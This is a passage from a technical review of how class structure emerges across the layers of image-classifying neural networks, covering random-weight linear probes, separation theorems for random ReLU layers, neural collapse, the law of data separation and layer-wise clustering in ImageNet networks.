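Alain and Bengio measured the untrained baseline on MNIST with linear probes. Their network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and they placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. With random weights, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% along the network. The 8% is presumably the error on the raw pixels. It is lower than the 12.0% in LeCun's list, which shows that even a pixel baseline depends on the classifier's training.

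Only the probes had been trained on labelled digits, so the result means that the untrained network's random weights make the digits easier for a linear classifier to learn.

The largest drop in error came at the first ReLU. This fits Wei and colleagues' result on injective linear steps, since the first convolution only computes weighted sums.

After training, the error fell from each probe to the next, except for a slight rise at the weighted sums of the first fully connected layer, which is also a linear step. Random weights had already removed six percentage points of error, so training could remove at most two more.

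### How random ReLU units separate two classes

Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, prove that a random layer can make two classes linearly separable without training if it is wide enough. They assume that all points lie within a distance $R$ of the origin and that points from different classes are at least $\delta$ apart. The layer computes $\text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$. Each unit's weight vector has length 1 and a random direction, and its bias is a random number between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is at least $R$.

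Each unit defines a flat boundary in pixel space, where its weighted sum is zero. On one side the unit is off, and on the other its output is the distance to the boundary. The proof begins with the image furthest from the origin, $x_i$, and looks for a unit that is on for $x_i$ but off for every image of the other class. If $x_j$ is an image of the other class, it is no further from the origin than $x_i$ and at least $\delta$ away from it, so

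$$\delta^2 \le \lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \lVert x_j\rVert^2 - 2\,x_i\cdot x_j \le 2\lVert x_i\rVert^2 - 2\,x_i\cdot x_j$$

Every such $x_j$ therefore lies at least $\delta^2/2R$ closer to the origin than $x_i$, measured along the direction of $x_i$. A boundary that crosses this gap roughly at right angles to $x_i$ separates $x_i$ from all images of the other class. A random unit has some small probability $p$ of producing such a boundary. The same argument applies to the second-furthest image if the furthest is ignored, and so on inwards. In the four-point network, ReLU($x+y$) is a unit of this kind for the image (1, 1), because it is on for (1, 1) and off for both images of class B.

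Once every image has its own unit, we can find suitable output weights by working outwards from the innermost image. That image's unit gets a positive weight if the image belongs to class A and a negative weight if it belongs to B. Each later unit gets a weight with the sign of its image's class, large enough to outweigh what the earlier units contribute for that image. Images further in stay correctly classified, because the new unit is off for those of the other class and moves the output in the right direction for those of its own class. All other units in the random layer get a weight of zero, so they don't affect the output.

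The required width follows from $p$. The chance that none of $n$ random units suits a particular image is at most $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that any of $N$ images lacks a unit is at most $N(1-p)^n$. To keep this below $\eta$, it is enough that

$$n \ge \frac{\log(N/\eta)}{p}, \qquad p = \frac{R}{8(d-1)\lambda}\left(\frac{\delta^2}{8R^2}\right)^d$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels. The power of $d$ appears because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is very rarely close to a given one. For ten classes, a layer ten times as wide can separate each class from the other nine.

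This theorem improved on *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021), which proved a similar guarantee for two random ReLU layers. *How Can Deep Rectifier Networks Achieve Linear Separability and Preserve Distances?* (An, Boussaid and Bennamoun, 2015) studied how ReLU layers can make classes linearly separable while limiting the change in distances between images. Its weights are not random, and the first layer needs at least twice as many units as there are inputs to preserve distances. The doubling is needed because a single ReLU unit loses the value of a negative sum $t$. A pair of units computing ReLU($t$) and ReLU($-t$) keeps it, since $t$ is the difference between their outputs. Layer 1 of the four-point network consists of two such pairs. For one family of examples in the plane, Wei and colleagues calculate that the construction by An and colleagues uses two layers,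 of four and two units, and that their own method needs a single layer of three.

### What the theorem implies for real images

The theorem requires layers far too wide to account for Alain and Bengio's result directly. In the four-point example, $R$ is $\sqrt{2}$ and $\delta$ is 2. The proof also works in two dimensions, where $p$ is 1/128 if $\lambda = R$. The theorem would then require 561 random units to guarantee a 95% probability of separation, although four well-chosen units are enough. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, $p$ would be below $2^{-784}$ even if $\delta$ had its largest possible value, $2R$, and the same guarantee would require more than $10^{236}$ units.

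Ghosal and colleagues also prove a bound without this exponential dependence on the number of pixels. It replaces $d$ with a quantity that depends on the data's Gaussian width, which measures how far the data extend in a random direction on average. Images that vary in only a few directions have a small Gaussian width, no matter how many pixels they contain. The required number of units then grows as a power of the number of images. But the bound includes an unspecified constant that depends on $\delta$ and $R$, so it doesn't give a specific number of units for MNIST.

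A more serious limitation is that the theorem holds whether or not the classes are meaningful. It only requires a minimum distance between images with different labels, and random labels can meet this condition as well as true ones. A sufficiently wide random layer would therefore also separate randomly labelled photographs, but the boundary would not help predict the labels of new images. The guaranteed margin, the distance from the boundary to the closest activation vector, is also tiny. In the four-point example it is about 0.00002, compared with 1 for the hand-built layer, and it shrinks roughly 17-fold with each additional image.

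Part of the theorem applies to new images. If small balls cover both classes, a wide random layer can separate everything inside the balls, and $N$ is then the number of balls rather than the number of images. Compact classes that lie far apart need fewer balls. But with 784 pixels, the radius of each ball has to be less than 1/3,000 of $R$ even in the best case, so a ball would rarely contain two different digit images.

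Practical networks also depart from the theorem's conditions. Biases usually start at zero, so a ReLU layer doubles its output when every pixel value doubles. Three images that differ only in contrast therefore stay on a straight line, and no flat boundary can separate the middle one from the other two. Alain and Bengio's first layer was also convolutional, so many of its units shared the same random weights.

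*Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) gives a rougher but more practical rule. A random layer tends to improve linear separability if it has more units than its input has dimensions, though improvement is less likely if the classes are already well separated. Convolutional layers easily meet the width condition. In the network that Waagen and colleagues used, 32 filters turn the 784 pixels of a digit into more than 20,000 activations, whereas a first layer of 100 units is too narrow to meet the condition.

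The probes most likely did well on digits they had not been trained on because MNIST images that are close together in pixel space usually belong to the same class, as the nearest-neighbour results show. A flat boundary in pixel space cannot make full use of this. Each random ReLU unit, however, is on in one region of pixel space and off in the rest, so a linear probe can combine many units to give different regions different scores. A new digit usually falls in the same region as similar training digits, so it gets similar scores.

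### Neighbours in an untrained network

If this explanation is right, a random layer should help a linear probe without bringing images of the same class closer together. Waagen and colleagues' measurements fit this prediction, although they come from a different network. It had four convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 512 units and an output layer of ten. The team tested five random initialisations per dataset. Before training, no layer up to and including the 512-unit layer significantly changed the average HP statistic. The first convolution changed it by at most 0.002 on MNIST and 0.017 on CIFAR-10, and the ReLU after that convolution changed it by at most 0.002 and 0.022.

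Waagen and colleagues connect this to a 1984 theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss. A random linear projection preserves all distances between $n$ points to within a factor of $1 \pm \epsilon$ if its output has on the order of $\log n/\epsilon^2$ dimensions. The theorem does not cover the ReLU, but Ghosal and colleagues note that random ReLU layers also tend to preserve distances.

Narrow layers preserve class structure less well. The untrained output layer, which reduces 512 activations to ten, lowered the average HP statistic by 0.18 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.14 to 0.22 on MNIST. Distortions can also accumulate over many layers. In a deliberately impractical experiment, Alain and Bengio trained an MLP on MNIST with 128 layers of 128 units and a connection that bypassed the first half. The connection made the network trainable, but the probes detected no useful signal in the bypassed half,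 even though its weights were not zero. Early layers can therefore lose class structure that is easy to find in the pixels.

### The effect of training

Waagen and colleagues then trained the networks and compared each layer with the same layer before training. The table shows how much the average HP statistic on training images changed, as a range over the five networks for each dataset.

| Position in the network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
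|---|---|---|
| First convolution, after ReLU | +0.001 to +0.003 | −0.012 to +0.029 |
| Second convolution, after ReLU | +0.002 to +0.005 | +0.032 to +0.095 |
| Third convolution, after ReLU | 0.000 to +0.002 | +0.117 to +0.184 |
| Fourth convolution, after ReLU | +0.001 to +0.003 | +0.011 to +0.190 |
| Fully connected layer, after ReLU | +0.010 to +0.012 | +0.237 to +0.279 |

Training made no significant difference at the first layer on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, the third convolution was the first layer where training significantly improved all five networks. On MNIST, this happened only at the fully connected layer, and the gain was small because the pixels already scored above 0.9.

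The significance test could have missed modest changes because it treats the 45 values before and after training as two separate samples instead of comparing each pair of classes with itself. CIFAR-10 pairs differ so much from one another that only changes in the average of about 0.07 or more reached significance. But the average change at the first layer on CIFAR-10 was only 0.008, compared with 0.145 at the third convolution.

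Training can still change the first layer in useful ways that this statistic does not measure. It might turn random filters into edge or colour detectors, which later layers need even though they do not group images by class. Alain and Bengio cite earlier work suggesting that filters in the first layers are general enough to work well on an entirely different set of images.

Waagen and colleagues also trained five networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with shuffled labels, so that any class structure had to come from memorisation. The HP statistic for the training images rose from about 0 to almost 1 by the output layer. Nearly all of this rise was in the fully connected layers, and the convolutional layers showed no consistent change. No layer consistently improved separation on images outside the training set.

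In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) compared how much of their input trained and random layers preserve. They studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder that uses the layer's activations to reconstruct the small patches it receives as input. In seven of the networks, the decoder recovered nearly all the variance of the patches at the first layer, but only 10% to 40% at the last layer with filters larger than one pixel.

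To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues randomized only the weights of the layer they were measuring, so that the trained and random versions received identical patches. The difference between the two versions varied across networks. In 11 of 13 models, a random layer preserved more of its input when it was given the trained weights' singular vectors, the directions along which weights stretch or shrink the input. These results measure how well pixels are preserved, not how images group by class, but they suggest that a first layer mostly re-encodes the image and discards little of it.

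### Why digits and photographs give different results

For centred digits, the pixels supply most of the class structure at the first hidden layer. Random weights in a wide layer make that structure easier for a linear classifier to use, and training then adds little. Training probably adds more in a narrow layer. The network with 100 hidden units that Xiao and colleagues trained classified about 97% of MNIST test digits correctly. Its output layer is a linear classifier on the hidden layer, so this accuracy measures how well a linear classifier can separate the digits there. Alain and Bengio's probe reached about 92% on what were presumably the pixels. A random layer with so many fewer units than pixels is less likely to produce such a gain, so much of it probably came from training. On Fashion-MNIST, the same kind of network was only about three percentage points more accurate than logistic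 regression on the pixels.

The first layers contain much less class structure when the images are photographs. Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The probe was wrong 99% of the time at the input, 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks and 88% after the third, but only 31% after the last. The early figures may understate the class structure, because Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the image before probing, which discards information about where a feature occurs.

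Alain and Bengio also followed probes on Inception v3 during training. At first every probe was wrong 100% of the time, far worse than on the untrained MNIST network. This is weak evidence about how much class structure random weights preserve in photographs, because each probe received only 1,000 randomly chosen activations. If the probes were trained alongside the network, they were also untrained at the start.

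The contrast between digits and photographs arises largely because pixel distances reflect different things in each. The distance between two centred digits of the same size mostly reflects the shape of their strokes. In a photograph, an animal can vary in position, size and background, and each of these differences changes a large share of the pixels. Waagen and colleagues warn that Euclidean (straight-line) distance may be a poor way to compare images that have not been aligned. Ships and frogs may separate well in CIFAR-10 pixels mainly because water and sky differ in colour from grass and leaves. Cats and dogs, which people often photograph in similar places, hardly separate at all.

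A wide random layer roughly preserves the distances between images, including those caused by the background. To group photographs by class, a network has to learn which differences to ignore. A single layer of small filters can do little of this because each unit receives only a few neighbouring pixels. Doimo found that the early layers of a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet removed structure irrelevant to classification before any class structure appeared. By layer 34, the images formed a single cluster with the classes still mixed.

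## How class grouping changes with depth

A depth profile shows how strongly each layer of a trained network groups images by class. Published profiles differ between networks. In some, the classes are well grouped halfway to the output and the later layers improve the grouping little. In others, grouping improves by about the same factor at every layer. In the 152-layer ImageNet network that Doimo studied, most images had few neighbours of their own class until shortly before the output.

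These networks classify different images, some have more layers than their task needs, and the researchers measured grouping in different ways. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and a few experiments vary one while keeping the others fixed.

### Digits and house numbers in a four-layer MLP

Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained two MLPs, each with four hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, one on MNIST and the other on SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house-number digits. They used t-SNE to map a layer's activation vectors for 2,000 test images onto a plane, then found each image's six nearest neighbours on the map. The neighbourhood hit is the average share of these neighbours that have the same label as the image.

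On MNIST, the raw pixels already had a neighbourhood hit of 89.12%. The last hidden layer scored 83.78% before training and 98.36% after it, about nine percentage points above the raw pixels. On SVHN, the last hidden layer scored only 20.94% before training and 67% after it. The first hidden layer of the trained SVHN network scored 52.78%, more than three-quarters of the last layer's score, and the other three layers together added 14 points.

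Rauber and colleagues also followed individual MNIST digits through the four trained layers. They used one t-SNE map as the starting layout for every layer's map and drew a line connecting each digit's successive positions. Few digits moved from one cluster to another, but some clusters became tighter or moved away from the rest, so Rauber and colleagues concluded that the layers after the first mainly refine existing clusters.

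Few digits changed cluster, which supports this conclusion, although a shared starting layout also helps keep clusters in place. The tightening is weaker evidence because t-SNE does not reliably preserve cluster sizes or the gaps between clusters.

### Collapse before the last layer

Parker and colleagues measured the activation vectors directly instead of using maps. They trained their six-layer MLP and two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, on each of five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes. They continued training after the networks had classified every training image correctly.

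In most of these networks, within-class variability fell steadily over the early layers and then levelled off. The class means behaved differently and kept moving apart in direction all the way to the last hidden layer. To measure this, Parker and colleagues drew a vector from the overall mean to each class mean and calculated the cosine of the angle between every two vectors. If $C$ classes are as evenly spread as possible, all these cosines equal

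$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For three classes, this gives angles of 120°. For ten, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96°. The average deviation from this ideal shrank with depth, including in layers where within-class variability had stopped falling.

The nearest-class-mean rule works best when classes are compact and their means are far apart, so it benefits from both changes. This is why its disagreement with the network's own predictions levelled off at a later layer than within-class variability did. The disagreement reached zero well before the last layer on MNIST and SVHN, but only in the final layers on CIFAR-100.

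CIFAR-100 was also an exception in that training did not significantly reduce within-class variability. The description of early layers compacting the classes and later layers spreading them out therefore fits the ten-class datasets better than CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

Parker and colleagues' choices also favoured collapse. They trained networks to minimise squared error because earlier work had found stronger collapse with it than with cross-entropy, the more common choice for classifiers. Their variability formula leaves out directions in which the class means do not differ.

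Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, used a measure that includes all directions. They divided the within-class variability by the total variability, which is the sum of the within-class and between-class parts, and counted a layer as collapsed when

$$\frac{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_W)+\text{Tr}(\Sigma_B)} < 0.2$$

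This is the same as requiring the plain ratio $\text{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\text{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$ to be below 0.25. In the four-point network, the fraction is 1 at the input, 2/3 at layer 1 and 0 at layer 2, so only layer 2 counts as collapsed.

They trained MLPs, convolutional networks and residual networks, in which connections bypass groups of layers, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In networks whose last layer collapsed, every layer from some earlier layer onward was also below the threshold. From that layer on, the nearest-class-mean rule was about as accurate as the whole network. The even spacing of the class means was clearest near the output, which agrees with Parker and colleagues' finding that the means keep spreading after the classes become compact.

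The weights of the collapsed layers suggest how the grouping continues. A layer with a thousand units can stretch or shrink its input by a different factor in each of up to a thousand directions. In the collapsed layers of the MLPs and residual networks, the factors were large and nearly equal in ten directions and much smaller in the rest. These ten were largely the directions in which the class means differed, so such a layer passes on the differences between classes and shrinks most of the variation within them.

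The layers before the collapse had no such structure. Images within a class varied in many directions, and the dimension of this variation rose with depth before it fell. Rangamani and colleagues suggest that the network first spreads the images over many dimensions, where a boundary between classes is easier to find, then keeps the directions that best distinguish the classes.

### A constant factor at every layer

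He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, report a simpler profile, with no layer at which the improvement stops. They trained MLPs with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST and measured what they call separation fuzziness, which is Parker and colleagues' pseudo-inverse measure without the division by the number of classes. If $D_0$ is the fuzziness of the raw images and $D_\ell$ the fuzziness after layer $\ell$, then He and Su's law is

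$$D_\ell \approx \rho^{\ell} D_0$$

where $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every layer. Each layer thus reduces the fuzziness by the same percentage, and a plot of $\log D_\ell$ against the layer number is a straight line.

In a 20-layer network, $\rho$ was 0.818, so each hidden layer removed about 18% of the remaining fuzziness and it took about three and a half layers to halve it. If the raw images had a fuzziness of 100, the law would give these values:

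| After layer | Fuzziness |
|---|---|
| 0 (pixels) | 100 |
| 5 | 36.6 |
| 10 | 13.4 |
| 15 | 4.9 |
| 19 (last hidden layer) | 2.2 |

Every layer makes the same relative improvement, but the first five layers remove 63 of the 100 units and the last four remove fewer than three. The curve would drop steeply and then seem to level off on a linear scale, but it would be straight on a logarithmic one. The choice of scale may therefore explain part of the difference between the steady progress that He and Su report and the plateau that Parker and colleagues describe.

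In nine networks, covering the three depths and three training methods, the correlation between layer number and the logarithm of the fuzziness was between −0.997 and −1.000. The four-layer networks are weak evidence, because almost any steady decline through only four points gives a strong correlation. The correlations of −0.997 to −0.999 in the 20-layer networks are much more informative.

The straight line appeared only after long training. Before training, the fuzziness could rise from one layer to the next. Early in training, the lower layers reduced it faster than the upper layers, which caught up later. In a 20-layer network, the line began to appear after 100 passes through the training images and became clearer over the next 500. Someone who measured the network early in training might conclude that grouping happens mostly in the first layers.

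The law also depends on batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's values across a batch of images to a standard mean and spread. The law did not appear when He and Su left this step out, so it doesn't describe plain MLPs like the one in the worked example of a handwritten 7. Even with batch normalisation, networks with only 20 units per layer separated the classes poorly, and convolutional networks followed the line less closely. In residual networks, the law held when He and Su counted each block of two or three layers as one step, but not from layer to layer.

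They offer one reason why equal steps might be desirable. Let $r_\ell = D_\ell/D_{\ell-1}$ be the factor by which layer $\ell$ changes the fuzziness, and let $R$ be the product of all these factors. If a disturbance of the weights adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ to every factor, the product changes by approximately

$$\varepsilon\,R\left(\frac{1}{r_1} + \frac{1}{r_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{r_{L-1}}\right)$$

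For a given $R$, the sum in brackets is smallest when all the factors are equal. For example, two layers can reduce the fuzziness to a quarter with factors of 0.5 and 0.5 or with factors of 0.25 and 1. Adding 0.01 to each factor raises the product from 0.25 to 0.2601 for the equal pair and to 0.2626 for the unequal pair. He and Su acknowledge that a real disturbance would probably not affect every layer equally. The argument also does not explain why training should find equal factors, and He and Su leave the mechanism as an open question.

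*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves a related result for networks without ReLUs. Under certain assumptions, including one about how the weights of successive layers balance, the ratio of within-class to between-class variability shrinks at least geometrically from layer to layer. The paper also fits straight lines to the logarithm of this measure in trained linear and ReLU networks.

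For example, suppose each layer leaves features unchanged along the directions that distinguish the class means and multiplies them by 0.9 along all other directions. If examples within a class differ only along those other directions, each layer multiplies the ratio of within-class to between-class variance by $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Rangamani and colleagues found weights of this general form in collapsed layers.

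However, such layers do not make the classes any easier for a linear classifier to separate, because they only rescale directions. The plain ratio can therefore fall steadily while linear separability does not improve. The fuzziness measure of He and Su would stay constant in this example, because it leaves out the directions that shrink. They note that linear transformations leave their measure roughly unchanged and conclude that the non-linear steps are essential to their law, so the proof for linear networks does not explain that law.

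### Late classes in an ImageNet network

In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues investigated at which layer images become organised by class. They cite Frosst, Papernot and Hinton's *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) for the general observation that classes start out mixed and end up in orderly clusters. They studied ResNet152, a residual network with 152 layers trained on ImageNet. They gave it 90,000 training images, 300 from each of 300 classes, and compared each image's 30 nearest neighbours at different layers.

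The raw images formed two large clusters, one mostly of light images and the other of dark ones. This division does not help with classification, and it disappeared within the first 34 layers. At layer 97 two new clusters appeared, which roughly separated animals from artefacts such as vehicles and tools. They lasted until layer 142, where they still contained 97% of the images. They then broke up into groups of related classes, and later into individual classes. At layer 145, for instance, there were clusters of dogs, of spiders and their relatives, and of four-wheeled vehicles.

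Doimo gives more measurements of the same transition in his thesis. The table combines them with the value for layer 142 from the earlier work. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how closely the clusters match the 300 classes.

| Layer | Share of 30 neighbours in the same class | ARI with the classes |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 0.10 | about 0 |
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
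| Output | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

Most of the increase occurred in nine layers, which make up the last three of the network's 50 residual blocks. From layer 10 to layer 142, replacing half of an image's neighbours took 20 to 30 layers. After layer 142, a single layer replaced 45% of them.

The low values before the transition still reflect some class structure. With 300 classes of equal size, random neighbours would share an image's class about 0.3% of the time, so a share of 0.10 at layer 142 is about thirty times chance. In a dataset with ten classes, 0.10 would be no better than chance. Neighbour shares from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are therefore comparable only after correcting for the number of classes.

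Hubs, which are images that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others, also reduce neighbour agreement in the middle of the network. At layer 34, one image was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. The most frequent hubs were simple pictures, such as a dot or blob on a nearly uniform background. A hub appears in the neighbour lists of images from every class, so it can lower agreement even where the activations contain usable class information.

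A layer can preserve most of its input and still change which images are closest together, for example by giving edges more weight than brightness. After the first layer of ResNet152, only about a fifth of an image's neighbours were the same as in the pixels. That layer may still have kept most of the image, since Spiridonov and colleagues found that a first layer can preserve most of its input.

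Doimo and colleagues found similar late transitions in other convolutional networks, including GoogLeNet and several ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks. In deeper networks, the rise tended to be more abrupt and was closer to the output, even relative to the total number of layers.

### How much the difficulty of the images explains

Harder datasets tend to need more layers before their classes are well grouped. Parker and colleagues used the same networks for all their datasets, so architecture cannot explain the contrast between MNIST and CIFAR-100. He and Su varied the depth of their networks to find which depth gave the lowest fuzziness at the last hidden layer. The best depth was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, which matches the order of difficulty one would expect from simple classifiers on the raw pixels.

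Doimo and colleagues attribute the late transition on ImageNet more specifically to the hierarchy of its classes, in which a Samoyed is a dog and a dog is an animal. The network separates the broad groups before the narrow ones. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have much less of this structure, so separating their classes takes fewer steps, and Doimo and colleagues report a much smoother profile for such datasets.

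In ResNet152, animals and artefacts separated about 45 layers before the first class clusters appeared, which supports this account. It is harder to say whether the hierarchy causes the delay, because ImageNet also has more classes than CIFAR-10, larger images and more varied backgrounds, and the networks trained on it are usually much deeper. Training one network on 300 closely related classes and another on 300 unrelated ones, with the same number of images in each, could separate these effects.

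Networks trained on the same images have different profiles, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. In his thesis, Doimo also studied a 24-block vision transformer trained on ImageNet. By block 12, about 40% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours shared its class. The share was around 58% between blocks 15 and 19 and reached 75% at the end. Some clusters dominated by one class existed in the middle of the transformer, whereas VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, formed its class clusters only in the last few layers.

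Doimo suggests two reasons for the difference. Each transformer block contains an attention step and two fully connected layers, so an image has already passed through many layers by the middle block. The transformer's activations also vary in fewer independent directions, which makes separate clusters easier to detect. His measurements differed too, since he used only the 1,024 activations that eventually determine the class for the transformer, but activations from every position in the image for the convolutional layers.

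The thesis went online in October 2025 but is dated November 2022, so its measurements are no more recent than those of Rangamani and colleagues or He and Su. In Majhi's newer measurements, from 2026, of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, neighbour agreement was also high well before the output.

### Spare layers

A network may have more layers than it needs for its dataset. If the classes are already well separated at layer 6 of 10, the remaining layers add little separation, and the profile becomes flat. A shallower network on the same data would then seem to group the classes late, but only because it has no extra layers.

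Rangamani and colleagues tested this with ten-layer MLPs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained only the lower layers and gave all the later ones fixed weights. Accuracy did not drop when they fixed layers 7 to 10, which had collapsed in the normally trained network, but it did when they also fixed some of layers 2 to 6.

The fixed weights are simple enough to work out what the later layers can do. For a hidden layer with $K$ units, the weight matrix is

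$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}\left(I - \frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T\right)$$

where $I$ leaves every value unchanged and $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ is a matrix of ones. The layer subtracts the average activation of all units from each unit and multiplies the result by a number just above 1. The ReLU then replaces negative values with 0. If we ignore biases and any normalisation, a unit that was more active than another stays more active, unless both become 0.

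The fixed output layer uses only the first ten units of the last hidden layer, one for each class, and predicts the class whose unit is most active. As long as that unit stays above the layer's average, the fixed layers preserve the classification already determined at layer 6. The experiment therefore shows that six trained layers can classify these images about as well as ten.

The experiment by Rangamani and colleagues doesn't establish that layers 7 to 10 do nothing in a normally trained network. They trained the lower layers with the fixed layers in place, so the lower layers could adapt to them. In an ordinary network, layer 6 may group the classes well but encode them in a way that only the trained later layers can convert into the right answer. Testing this would require replacing the later layers after training without letting the earlier ones adjust.

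The layer at which collapse begins also depends on the threshold. If the plain ratio of within-class to between-class variability starts at 2 and falls by 30% at every layer, it is 0.34 after layer 5 and 0.24 after layer 6, so collapse begins at layer 6 by Rangamani and colleagues' criterion. A network can therefore have a layer where collapse begins even though every layer reduces the ratio by the same factor.

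He and Su's results suggest that extra layers can still reduce fuzziness. In their 20-layer networks, fuzziness kept falling through the final layers, but each layer reduced it by a smaller proportion, on average, than in 8-layer networks trained on the same Fashion-MNIST images. The 20-layer networks also ended with slightly more fuzziness, which He and Su attribute to the difficulty of training very deep networks. Since the 20-layer network in the example reduced fuzziness to about 2.2% of its initial value, the corresponding 8-layer network must have multiplied it by less than about 0.58 at each hidden layer, on average.

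Doimo and colleagues found that on ImageNet, the transition occurred later relative to total depth in the deeper ResNets. If those networks had layers left over after separating the classes, it should have occurred earlier. The many layers in the middle of ResNet152 each change the neighbours only slightly, but linear probes on the same network show that they are not redundant by every measure.

### Probes and clusters in the same network

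Doimo's comparison of linear probes with clusters in ResNet152 gives the clearest evidence that the choice of measure matters. He trained probes on selected layers using 75,000 of the 90,000 images and tested them on the other 15,000. The probes' accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost linearly with depth, but the ARI between clusters and classes stayed near zero for most of the network and rose only after layer 142.

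Both profiles describe the same trained weights and the same images, so the difference cannot come from the difficulty of the data or the number of layers. A probe can divide the classes wherever a flat boundary exists, even if the images are spread evenly on both sides of it, but Doimo's clustering algorithm requires a region with few images between the classes. Through most of ResNet152, the classes thus become easier to separate with a flat boundary before gaps open between them.

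Once a probe's accuracy reaches its maximum, it cannot distinguish between the remaining layers. When Doimo probed ResNet152 only for whether an image showed an animal or an object, accuracy stopped rising around layer 124, but the clusters continued to change from two broad groups into individual classes.

In the vision transformer, the two measures agreed more closely. Probe accuracy on the 300 classes peaked around block 18, and the ARI with the classes began to rise at block 13.

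Neighbour agreement usually falls between the two. At layer 148 of ResNet152, half of an image's neighbours shared its class, but the ARI was still only 0.12. Many clusters still combined several related classes, so an image of one dog breed could have mostly neighbours of the same breed but belong to a cluster that contained other breeds.

Small networks show a similar gap. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network that Rauber and colleagues trained classified 78.7% of the 2,000 test images correctly, but the neighbourhood hit of its last hidden layer was only 53.43%. The output layer can use all 512 units of that layer, whereas the neighbourhood hit depends on a two-dimensional map. The map may account for some of the gap. Some may also come from classes whose images lie close together but can still be separated by a flat boundary.

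Doimo and colleagues offer a related explanation for why earlier studies found smoother changes with depth. Those studies compared layers using measures of overall correlation, which can respond to broad groupings such as animals and artefacts long before individual classes separate. When Doimo and colleagues modified one of these measures to give weight only to very close images, it gave results much like those of their own neighbour-based measure.

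### Training images and new images

Most of these profiles describe images that the network was trained on. That includes Parker and colleagues' measurements, He and Su's fuzziness and Doimo's neighbour shares on ImageNet. Classes can be more tightly grouped for those images than for new ones. In the last hidden layer of Rauber and colleagues' SVHN networks, the neighbourhood hit fell from 71.43% for training images to 67% for test images in the MLP, and from 93.83% to 85.02% in the convolutional network.

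He and Su suggest that an even profile is a sign that a network will do well on new images. They compared two networks with about the same training accuracy. The one that followed their law classified 23.85% of test images correctly, compared with 19.67% for the other, in which they had frozen part of the training. Both accuracies are low, and one pair of networks is not enough to separate the effect of an even profile from other effects of freezing. He and Su also found networks that performed well on test images without following the law. Further training could make these networks follow it, with about the same or better test performance.

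Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that separating the classes too strongly can make a network overfit. They reason that to do well on new images, a network must learn features that stay the same across irrelevant changes, and that it can learn these only if the classes remain partly entangled. If they are right, mixed classes in a hidden layer may help the network, and the strongest possible grouping at every layer would be a poor goal for training.

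Images of the same class can also become neighbours without training on labels. Doimo measured this in iGPT, a transformer trained to generate images. At layer 20, about 35% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours shared its ImageNet class, close to the 37% at the output of AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier trained with those labels. The share fell back to zero in iGPT's later layers, which prepare the pixel predictions.

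## How training moves from one on/off pattern per image to one per class

In small networks, images of the same class usually draw closer together gradually from layer to layer, but their on/off patterns can change much more abruptly. In the larger MLPs that Davel and colleagues trained, the patterns went from nearly one per image to nearly one per class in only a few layers.

The change is visible in single units. Davel and colleagues plotted the percentage of images in each digit class that activated each unit of a network trained on MNIST, with ten hidden layers of 100 units. Most units in the first two hidden layers were on for some images from several classes. In deeper layers, each unit was on for virtually all images of a class or for none.

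### Layer perplexity

To measure this change, Davel and colleagues count the patterns within a class in a way that takes account of how often each one occurs. Suppose class $c$ has $N_c$ images, and $n_i$ of them produce pattern $i$ at layer $\ell$. The entropy of the patterns and the layer perplexity are

$$H(c,\ell) = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_c}\,\ln\frac{n_i}{N_c}, \qquad P(c,\ell) = e^{H(c,\ell)}$$

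Layer perplexity is the effective number of patterns. It is 1 if all images of the class share one pattern and $N_c$ if every image has its own. For an invented class of eight images, it might change like this:

| Layer | Images per pattern | Distinct patterns | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 2.08 | 8 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.21 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 7, 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
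| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

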